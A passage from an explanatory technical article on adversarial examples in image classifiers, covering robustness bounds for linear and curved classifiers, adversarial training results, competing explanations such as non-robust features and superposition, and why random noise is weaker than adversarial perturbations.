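Part of the gap between the linear and quadratic limits therefore comes from the looser proof in the quadratic case. The quadratic theorem does not establish whether robust quadratic classifiers exist for these images, and only measurements can show whether training produces them.

### Curved boundaries on digits and photographs

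Fawzi and colleagues trained five SVMs on each task. Three had polynomial boundaries of degree one, two and three. The other two used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which builds the score from bumps centred on training images. Narrower bumps allow a more intricate boundary.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: ρ_adv | Photographs: test error | Photographs: ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
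| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The results on digits support the flexibility claim fairly well. Within each type of classifier, polynomial and RBF, the more flexible ones are more robust. Robustness triples from linear to cubic, and the narrow RBF classifier is the most robust, at 44% of the class distance. The four curved classifiers all had zero training error, so differences in risk can't explain their differences in robustness. The wide RBF classifier is less robust than the quadratic one, but there is no obvious way to compare the flexibility of RBF and polynomial kernels.

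The results on photographs give the claim little support. Curved boundaries cut the test error by a quarter or more, but the quadratic classifier is no more robust than the linear one, and only the narrow RBF classifier is clearly more robust than the linear one. Fawzi and colleagues describe all five classifiers as non-robust. They suggest using a still more flexible family or a better training algorithm, and think the better algorithm could work because the quadratic limit leaves room for improvement. That limit is weak evidence, for the reasons above. Nearest-neighbour classification is better evidence, since its average robustness on the same training images is about 0.2, more than three times the best value in the table. Low flexibility can't be the whole explanation if a flexible family contains, or can approximate, boundaries much more robust than the ones training finds.

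The way Fawzi and colleagues measured robustness also tends to favour curved boundaries. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that flips the label, and when the boundary is curved it may miss that change and find a larger one. The robustness figures for curved classifiers can therefore be too high but, apart from rounding, not too low.

### Depth and width in neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues had no theorem to test for neural networks, so they looked for the same trend by experiment. They trained small convolutional networks with one, two or three hidden layers on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as the size of the smallest change that flips the label, divided by the length of the image vector. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error of about 35%.

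Adding a second layer raised robustness considerably, but adding a third raised it only a little. In a one-layer network, increasing the width from 10 to 100 feature maps had almost no effect. All the robustness values were below 0.03, so on average a change of less than 3% of an image's length was enough to change its label. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, scored about 0.003 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The figures for the two datasets aren't comparable, but the VGG results show that depth doesn't guarantee robustness. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that extra layers help shallow networks but make only a moderate difference to deep ones.

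Even the gain from the second layer is hard to interpret. Each network added a layer on top of the previous network, which was kept fixed, so the layers were never trained together. Early stopping may also affect robustness by itself. And a network that gets a third of its images wrong is a poor model of the accurate classifiers that the theory is about.

### Larger networks with ordinary training

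Networks have since grown much larger, but size alone has not made them stable. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested versions of DINOv2 with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. DINOv2 is a network that turns images into features for other tasks, in this case retrieving photographs of the same landmark. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 3 of its 255 brightness steps. Without a defence, the retrieval score of all three versions fell below 1.6% under every attack.

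A broader comparison seems to show the opposite. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4 percentage points on average, while a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so neither trend is purely the effect of one factor.

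The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Zimmerli and colleagues covered images with geometric masks, added noise and other corruptions, or used artistic renderings of the same objects. These changes can be large and visible, and the attacker doesn't adapt them to the network's weights. The largest DINOv2 model was the most robust of all 36 under such attacks, with an attack success rate of 10.3%. So one family of networks can be the most robust to visible distortions and still fail almost completely against tiny changes chosen by an optimiser. ρ_adv measures resistance to these tiny changes, and ordinary training at a larger scale has done little to improve it.

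### Adversarial training

The alternative that Fawzi and colleagues mentioned, a better training algorithm, has worked much better. Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed inputs. At each step an attack looks for the change δ, within a fixed limit, that raises the network's loss L the most, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original label y. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that

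minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The limit of 8/255 is standard for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with a typical ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares networks trained for robustness. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The true value may be lower, because a better attack could succeed where these fail. Unlike ρ_adv, robust accuracy counts images instead of averaging distances.

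Training can greatly change the robustness of a single network design. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a WideResNet-28-10, a common image network with 28 layers, has an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack after ordinary training. A copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query* lists a network of the same design, trained adversarially with extra data, with a clean accuracy of 88.25% and a robust accuracy of 60.04%. The design allows the same family of boundaries in both cases, so an inflexible design can't explain why the first network fails on images that the second gets right.

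Flexibility does matter when networks are trained for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the number and quality of images. With good images, extra computing power was best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Enlarging the network without enough data wasted compute. For the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, while an earlier record holder with 267 million had reached 70.69%. Their largest run, with a deeper network and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71%, compared with 59.53% for a leading model in 2019. None of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in 2026 scored higher than 73.71%.

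Other work on robust training also finds that size helps, within limits. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) finds that for certifiably robust 1-Lipschitz networks, the benefit of more data eventually shrinks if the network stays the same size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites vision studies in which both depth and width improved robustness, whereas robustness stayed flat as width increased in the small networks of 2017. It considers the effect of scale on language models unresolved. In *RobustBlack* (2024), moving from the "base" to the "large" version of two modern designs, both trained with an elaborate form of adversarial training, made AutoAttack less successful but had no effect on black-box attacks, which work without access to the network's weights.

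Larger networks are unlikely to close the remaining gap to human performance soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the team's best network got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. On the valid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. If people also classified correctly every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Three people from the same team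 are a small sample, but the result suggests that a change of 8/255 per pixel is sometimes large enough to alter the true label. Even a perfectly flexible and well-trained classifier should change its answer in those cases.

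## Other explanations of adversarial examples

Low flexibility can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because the same network design can be fragile after ordinary training and fairly robust after adversarial training. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and disagree mainly about whether an adversarial perturbation exploits a flaw in the classifier or a real pattern in the data.

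### Low-probability pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" in the space of images. The pockets are so improbable that test images and random noise almost never fall in one, yet nearly every image is close to one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it.

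Tanay and Griffin turned this comparison into a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite sign. A random number is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. A neural network can't produce this rule exactly because the network's scores vary continuously, so any image with a positive score has a small region around it in which all scores are positive.

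Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also found direct evidence against small, scattered pockets of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they moved a digit steadily along one adversarial direction, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. They also compared the mistakes that a deep network and a shallow linear classifier made on the same altered digits. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, which would be surprising if each had its own irregular pockets.

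The networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST also seem to share adversarial directions more than the exact locations of adversarial examples. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network gave the other an error of only 5.9%, but enlarging them without changing their direction raised that error to 43%.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Adding a perturbation η to an image x changes a linear score from w·x to w·x + w·η. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With d pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score changes by

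ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd.

If every weight is 1 or −1, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 can move the score by 7.84. With 10,000 pixels, the same change can move it by 100.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but many of their components are nearly linear because this makes training easier. To test whether a linear approximation was good enough to fool them, Goodfellow and colleagues invented the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the network's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in a single step. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4%, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in those mistakes.

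These are large changes by the Euclidean norm. Shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation of length 7, whereas one of length 3.96 can turn one natural digit into another. The attack on a photograph was more striking because an ε of 0.007 changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave it.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score w·x also grows with the number of pixels. Dube (2018) made the same objection in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*. In the line images example, a vertical image's score and the effect of darkening every pixel both grow in proportion to √d, so the image reaches the boundary when the darkening equals the brightness offset, whatever the number of pixels. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin also showed this with a stable linear classifier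 for half-black and half-white images.

Dube's conclusion that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples is too strong, however, because the linear digit classifier that Fawzi and colleagues trained does suffer from them. The linearity argument works when the classes differ only slightly along the weight vector, so that a small change along that vector can outweigh the difference. The linear theorem expresses this condition through the distance between the class means.

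Fawzi and colleagues accept part of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity account. Both groups reject extreme non-linearity as the cause of adversarial examples and expect suitable non-linear classifiers to be more robust. But Fawzi and colleagues treat a flat boundary as a problem only when it is too simple for the task, while Goodfellow and colleagues think linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples.

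Goodfellow and colleagues also found a practical obstacle to more flexible classifiers. They tried networks with quadratic units, and every model that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high training error.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the observation that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within this part, but its position elsewhere doesn't affect accuracy.

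In the simplest case, the sheet of dots, all four dots lie on the horizontal axis, so the data do not vary vertically. Rotating the vertical boundary by 80 degrees around 0 leaves every dot on its original side. But the average distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 2 cos 80°, or about 0.35, and the shortest path from each dot across the boundary is now almost vertical.

If the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt, some labels change. For normally distributed data centred on the crossing point, tilting an upright boundary by an angle θ changes a share of the labels equal to

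(1/π) arctan(√(v/V) tan θ),

where v is the variance in the direction of the tilt and V is the variance across the original boundary. When v is a millionth of V, a tilt of 89 degrees changes only 1.8% of the labels but makes the average distance to the boundary about 57 times smaller.

Overfitting, or fitting accidental patterns in the training set, can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise but kept the old labels. An SVM with regularization, a penalty on large weights, misclassified nearly half of the noise images and tilted only 3 degrees from the line between the class means. Without regularization, the SVM classified all the noise images correctly, but its tilt was 87 degrees. By the formula for error-free linear classifiers, the larger tilt reduces the average distance to the boundary from about 34 to less than 2.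 The perturbations became faint and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

Tanay and Griffin saw the same effect when separating the digits 3 and 7. Weakening the regularization in steps increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt, so some tilt was useful. They attributed the adversarial examples up to that intermediate tilt to the limited expressiveness of linear classifiers, an explanation close to the flexibility claim, and those beyond it to overfitting. They suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the adversarial examples caused by overfitting.

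Szegedy and colleagues also found that stronger regularization made their linear digit classifier more robust but less accurate. A much stronger penalty on the weights increased the average perturbation needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, and raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

This remedy is harder to extend to deep networks because the penalty works only if the weights apply directly to the pixels. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, a regularized SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Averaging several networks, which should cancel their individual quirks, doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, and the group still had an error of 91.1% on examples designed to fool all of it.

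### Non-robust features

The most influential rival explanation treats adversarial perturbations as changes to real patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing each image within a fixed limit. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such a feature.

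To test whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features, they relabelled adversarial examples in four steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network predict that class. The limit for CIFAR-10 was a Euclidean length of 0.5.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
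4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

In one version the target classes were random. In the other, each class received the label of the next class in the list, so airplanes were labeled "automobile". The second dataset was a nine-class version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
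| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second version is the stronger test. With random targets, some visible information about the target class could leak into the images, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh measured a small effect of this kind. With next-class targets, a network that relied on visible features would learn to label airplanes as automobiles and get almost every test image wrong. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations carried information about the target classes.

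Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set with most non-robust features removed. They replaced each image with an unrelated one, which they adjusted until an adversarially trained network computed the same internal features for both. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training.

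This account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling method to medical classification. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, including some that robust networks classify better. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only for supervised training, where the network learns from labels. If so, their usefulness depends on the training objective as well as the data.

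The main reply is that not every adversarial example relies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and that a new network cannot learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features. Relabelling shows that useful non-robust features exist, but it doesn't show what share of adversarial examples depends on them.

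### Is instability a cause or a symptom?

The brightness offset in the line images is a useful non-robust feature. Fawzi and colleagues call it a "valid concept" for the task, although it is hard to see. In the 2 × 2 images with an offset of 0.05, brightness and the direction of the line both predict the class perfectly, but reversing the brightness offset takes a much smaller perturbation than changing the line's direction.

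The relabelling experiment would work on these images too. Suppose we darken every pixel of the vertical images by 0.1 and label them "horizontal", then brighten the horizontal images by the same amount and label them "vertical". A linear SVM trained on the altered images would learn to use brightness and classify all the originals correctly. A quadratic classifier could instead learn line direction with the labels reversed, and would then misclassify every original. The same competition between features probably explains why accuracy was lower with next-class targets than with random ones.

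In this example, "instability" describes a symptom, which is that the boundary is close to the images. It is close because the difference in brightness is small and a linear classifier can't use the direction of the line. The linear theorem helps explain the symptom by deriving the short distance from the class means. For deep networks, measuring low robustness doesn't identify its cause.

Useful non-robust features can also cause boundary tilting without any overfitting. Suppose two classes have centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with normally distributed points whose standard deviation is 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. A vertical boundary classifies 84% of the points correctly, and the points lie about 1.2 from it on average. The most accurate boundary is almost horizontal and makes almost no errors, but the points lie only about 0.1 from it on average. More data would not remove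 this tilt. For Gaussian classes of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on such low-variance directions, even though they are informative.

### Experiments that compare causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested several explanations by changing one factor at a time. To test the linearity explanation, they trained networks on MNIST with increasingly strong penalties on the weights. The penalties clearly changed the networks' confidence under attack but had no consistent effect on accuracy. This provides little evidence about linearity itself, because smaller weights can lower a network's confidence without making it less linear or moving its decision boundary.

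Their comparison of datasets is more informative. They trained the same network design on three tasks, each with eleven classes and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the first task, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to many different pictures, so images of one class often differed more than images of different classes.
- The second task used ordinary ImageNet categories.
- The third used random images whose pixel values all fell within one of eleven brightness bands, so the classes were far apart compared with the variation inside them.

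Accuracy under attack was lowest for the styles, higher for the ordinary categories and highest for the brightness bands. Robustness fell when Li and colleagues made the bands overlap, which supports the view that class separation matters, as the Fawzi bounds suggest. The bands also show that brightness can be a robust feature. Neighbouring bands differ by about 24 of 256 brightness steps at every pixel, much more than the faint offset in the line images.

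Another of their experiments fits the idea that overfitting moves the boundary closer. They removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten shallow networks had all consistently misclassified. A deeper network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack, but slightly less accurate on clean images, than one trained after removing the same number of images at random.

All these tests used the one-step gradient sign attack. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack because a strong one might have defeated every network and hidden the differences between them. A network that resists this attack can still fail against a better one, so their results rank the networks only against a weak attack and don't measure the distance to the decision boundary.

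### Superposition

A newer proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, but increasing one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker could combine many small interferences of this kind into a large error.

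Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the primary one. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents this idea as complementing work on decision boundaries, since overlapping features help determine which way a boundary faces.

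*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives another explanation for the ResNet18 result. If adversarial training makes a network lose its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. On synthetic data with known features, the ones that disappeared were exactly the non-robust ones. The fall in superposition could therefore be a by-product of increased robustness, and the ResNet18 result alone is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

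Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. The linear classifier for the line images uses a single feature, brightness, and is still unstable. But interference could make networks that store many features more vulnerable.

### Which accounts conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. The linear theorem holds whether a classifier's boundary is close to the data because of overfitting or because the classifier uses a faint but reliable pattern, and boundary tilting describes the geometry in both cases. Linearity helps explain how an attacker can find a harmful direction quickly, and non-robust features can explain why that direction matters.

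The overfitting and non-robust feature explanations disagree about whether adversarial perturbations help classify new images. If a perturbation exploits only an accident of the training set, its direction should be useless for classifying other images, whereas if it changes a real feature, another network should be able to learn from it. The relabelling results support the feature explanation for many perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but Nakkiran's examples show that a perturbation's direction can also be useless for classifying other images.

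The claim that flexibility improves robustness conflicts with the feature account only if it means that more flexible classifiers will be more robust after ordinary training. If a non-robust feature improves accuracy, ordinary training favours its use in a flexible classifier as much as in a simple one. In the SVM results, robustness rose with flexibility for digits but barely changed for photographs. Both results are compatible with the weaker claim that flexible families contain more robust classifiers. Finding those classifiers may require a training objective that penalises reliance on non-robust features, as adversarial training does.

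## Why random noise is so much weaker than an adversarial perturbation

The MNIST network that Szegedy and colleagues tested was far more accurate on images with random noise than on images with much smaller adversarial perturbations. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that robustness to random noise, ρ_unif, exceeds adversarial robustness, ρ_adv, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

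### How far a random push moves an image towards the boundary

For a linear classifier, only the component of a perturbation along the weight vector w changes the score. The label flips when this component points towards the boundary and is at least as long as Δ_adv(x), the distance to the boundary. An adversarial perturbation lies entirely along w, whereas random noise is spread over all d dimensions of the input space.

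A random direction can be written as a vector of length 1 with d coordinates. Their squares add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. For an image with 784 pixels this is 1/28. Half of all random pushes move the image away from the boundary, and the rest usually have to be about 28 times as long as an adversarial push to move it equally far towards the boundary.

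The definition of ρ_unif requires the noise to flip the decision only with a small probability ε, so the proof depends on how often u has an unusually large component towards the boundary. Imagine a sphere of radius η around x. The flat boundary slices a cap off this sphere, and noise of length η flips the decision if it ends on the cap. The cap's share of the surface is the probability that u₁, the component of u towards the boundary, is at least τ = Δ_adv(x)/η. For any τ from 0 up to 1, Fawzi and colleagues showed that

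(1/12)(1 − τ²)^d ≤ P(u₁ ≥ τ) ≤ 2e^(−τ²d/2).

For a fixed positive τ, both limits shrink exponentially as d grows, so in high dimensions almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, where u₁ is nearly zero. This is called concentration of measure. The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Choose η so that the upper limit equals ε, which gives η = √d·Δ_adv(x)/√(2 ln(2/ε)). Noise of this length flips the decision with probability at most ε, so the radius that ρ_unif averages is at least this large.
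2. Choose η so that the lower limit equals ε, which gives η = Δ_adv(x)/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)). Noise of this length flips the decision with probability at least ε, so the radius is at most this large. This value is never more than √d·Δ_adv(x)/√(1 − 12ε).
3. Average both results over the data.

For any linear classifier and any positive ε below 1/12, the theorem is therefore

C₁(ε)√d·ρ_adv ≤ ρ_unif ≤ C₂(ε)√d·ρ_adv,

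where C₁(ε) = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂(ε) = 1/√(1 − 12ε).

### The ratio on digits and photographs

With ε = 0.01, C₁ is 0.31 and C₂ is 1.07. For MNIST digits, with d = 784, the noise robustness must be between 8.6 and 30 times the adversarial robustness. The sharper expression in step 2 lowers the upper bound to 19.

In high dimensions, u₁ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so it exceeds 2.33/√d with probability 1%. The ratio is therefore about √d/2.33, which is 12 for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072.

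Fawzi and colleagues measured ρ_unif for most of their SVMs by trying 500 random perturbations of each length on every training image. The ratios in the table follow from their rounded figures.

| Classifier | Digits: ρ_unif | Digits: ratio to ρ_adv | Photographs: ρ_unif | Photographs: ratio to ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.97 | 12 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Quadratic | 2.15 | 11 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Cubic | 2.51 | 10 | 0.89 | 22 |
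| Flat-boundary approximation | – | 12 | – | 24 |

The match for the linear classifiers is partly luck, because a ρ_adv rounded to 0.04 allows any ratio from about 21 to 27. We also learn little about the data from it, because the ratio for a flat boundary depends only on d and ε, not on the input. A clear mismatch would have suggested an error in the measurements. The quadratic and cubic results are more informative, because the theorem does not cover curved boundaries and the ratio could have been very different.

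The RBF classifiers have no noise robustness values because they often assign one class to small pockets of the input space and the other class to everything else. Random noise of any length may almost never move an image from outside the pockets into one, so the image's noise robustness can be infinite.

Noise that changes the linear digit classifier's label only 1% of the time is almost as long as the image, which has length 1, and longer than the class distance of 0.72.

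### A ratio does not limit either quantity

As the number of dimensions d rises, the adversarial robustness ρ_adv shrinks in proportion to 1/√d only if the noise robustness stays fixed. The noise robustness could instead grow while ρ_adv stays fixed, so the theorem does not show that adversarial robustness falls as d rises.

The line images are an example of the second case. Fawzi and colleagues set the brightness offset to a = 0.1/√d, so that the best error-free linear classifier has a ρ_adv of 0.1 at every image size. At 2,500 pixels, the classifier's robustness to noise was at least 15 times ρ_adv, and about 21 times by the normal approximation. Adding pixels made this classifier more robust to noise without changing its adversarial robustness. If the offset were the same at every size, both kinds of robustness would grow with the number of pixels.

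Later papers interpret the ratio in opposite ways. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calls it a "blessing of dimensionality", because a classifier can withstand a lot of noise even on images very close to its boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) infers that adversarial robustness must be very small when the dimension is high enough, and that this explains why adversarial perturbations are imperceptible. This inference also requires that noise robustness not grow with the dimension. Whether higher-resolution images are easier to attack is a separate question.

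The same contrast appears when a model predicts a number instead of a label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression on Gaussian inputs. As the dimension grows, the loss from perturbations vanishes if we ignore even a small fixed share of the possible perturbations, while the loss from the worst perturbation does not.

### Partly random noise and curved boundaries

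Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 paper used the term semi-random noise for cases between random noise and a fully adversarial perturbation. The attacker is given m random directions and looks for the smallest combination of them that changes the label. The attacker can only move back and forth along one random line when m = 1, but can reach every point when m = d, and so needs a perturbation of size only Δ_adv.

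For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the shortest perturbation within the chosen directions that changes the label is parallel to the part of w that lies in them. If the m directions are random, this part has on average m/d of the squared length of w, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted adversarial one. When m is at least 250, the true factor is close to this value with high probability.

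Because of the square root, an attacker gains a lot from controlling even a small share of the dimensions. With only 1% of them, the attacker needs a perturbation just ten times the minimum. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is 388, so a perturbation in a single random direction must be on the order of 388 times the minimum. If the attacker can combine ten random directions, the factor falls to about 123.

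A curved boundary can bend away before a nearly parallel perturbation reaches it. A boundary with the curvature of a ball of radius q bends by about L²/(2q) over a distance L. The perturbation has a length of about √(d/m)·Δ_adv, so the boundary bends by about (d/m)Δ_adv²/(2q). This is small compared with Δ_adv only if q is much larger than (d/m)Δ_adv.

The theorem for curved boundaries makes this condition exact. Let q be the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side at its most sharply curved point. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the factor is still √(d/m), up to constants, if

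q ≥ 5ζ(d/m)·Δ_adv.

ζ depends on m and on the required probability that the result holds, and it is close to 1 when m is large. When m is 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be more than 500 times the distance to the boundary.

The condition is far stricter for purely random noise. A single random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary, so ζ is about 1,100 for the result to hold with a probability of 80%. On MNIST, the radius would then have to be more than four million times the distance, so the boundary would have to be practically flat. The theorem therefore explains much less about fully random noise on curved boundaries than about semi-random noise.

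Fawzi and colleagues also measured semi-random noise on two small networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and two larger ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest perturbation in a random subspace with the smallest one overall. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the predicted ratio was 10, and the averages were between 10.4 and 11.0. With a quarter of the dimensions, the predicted ratio was 2, and every average was within about 1% of it. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. They found both perturbations with an optimiser, so either may be longer than the true minimum, but errors of similar size would largely cancel in the ratio.

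These results suggest that the boundaries are fairly flat near ordinary images, though they don't measure q. Global curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, spanned by the image's adversarial direction and a random direction. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where the regions of three classes met. The theorem allows for those corners because it considers each pair of classes separately. But a few slices can miss sharp bends elsewhere.

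They also showed that an attacker needs little freedom. They allowed only perturbations made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which gave the attacker one dimension for every 228 in the image. One combination changed the network's label to "pineapple" even though it was too faint to see. The words are not a random subspace, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but its factor of √228, or about 15, may explain why the perturbation could be so faint.

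### Noise of other kinds

The factor √d assumes noise that treats all directions alike. Franceschi and colleagues worked out what happens when it does not.

If the noise changes each pixel independently and uniformly up to some maximum, and we measure both the noise and the adversarial perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm, then the ratio of the noise size to the perturbation size needed to change the label is, up to constants, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The ratio is √d if all weights are equal in size, about 0.8√d if the weight vector has a random direction, and 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel, because the other pixels then have no effect. For noise from a ball in the ℓp norm, the general formula is d^(1/p)‖w‖_r/‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

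Gaussian noise can also vary more in some directions than in others. If its total variance is 1 and its variance along w is v, the ratio is about 1/√v, up to constants. When the variance is equal in all directions, v is 1/d and the ratio is √d. High dimension therefore protects against noise only when little of the variance is along w. In the line images, a random flicker that brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount has all its variance along w, so the ratio is about 1 regardless of the dimension.

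For curved boundaries, Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature condition with a simpler one. Near the image, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes that are much closer to each other than to the image. This condition allows the sharp creases that many neural networks' boundaries have, whereas the 2016 theorem requires a smooth boundary.

They tested their predictions on VGG-19 and on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. With a constant fitted to the digits, they accurately predicted VGG-19's robustness to noise for every norm they tried. The theory also predicts how coarsely an image's brightness values can be rounded before the label changes, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. As predicted, most ImageNet photographs kept their label when brightness was rounded to eight levels (3 bits), even though this visibly damaged the images.

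The predictions were less accurate for noise that affected only nearly white pixels. For this noise, the predicted ratio is between ½√d and 2√d when ε is 15%. The measured ratio fell in this range for most images, but sometimes exceeded it for images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often part of the background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to them.

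### From errors in noise to the distance of the boundary

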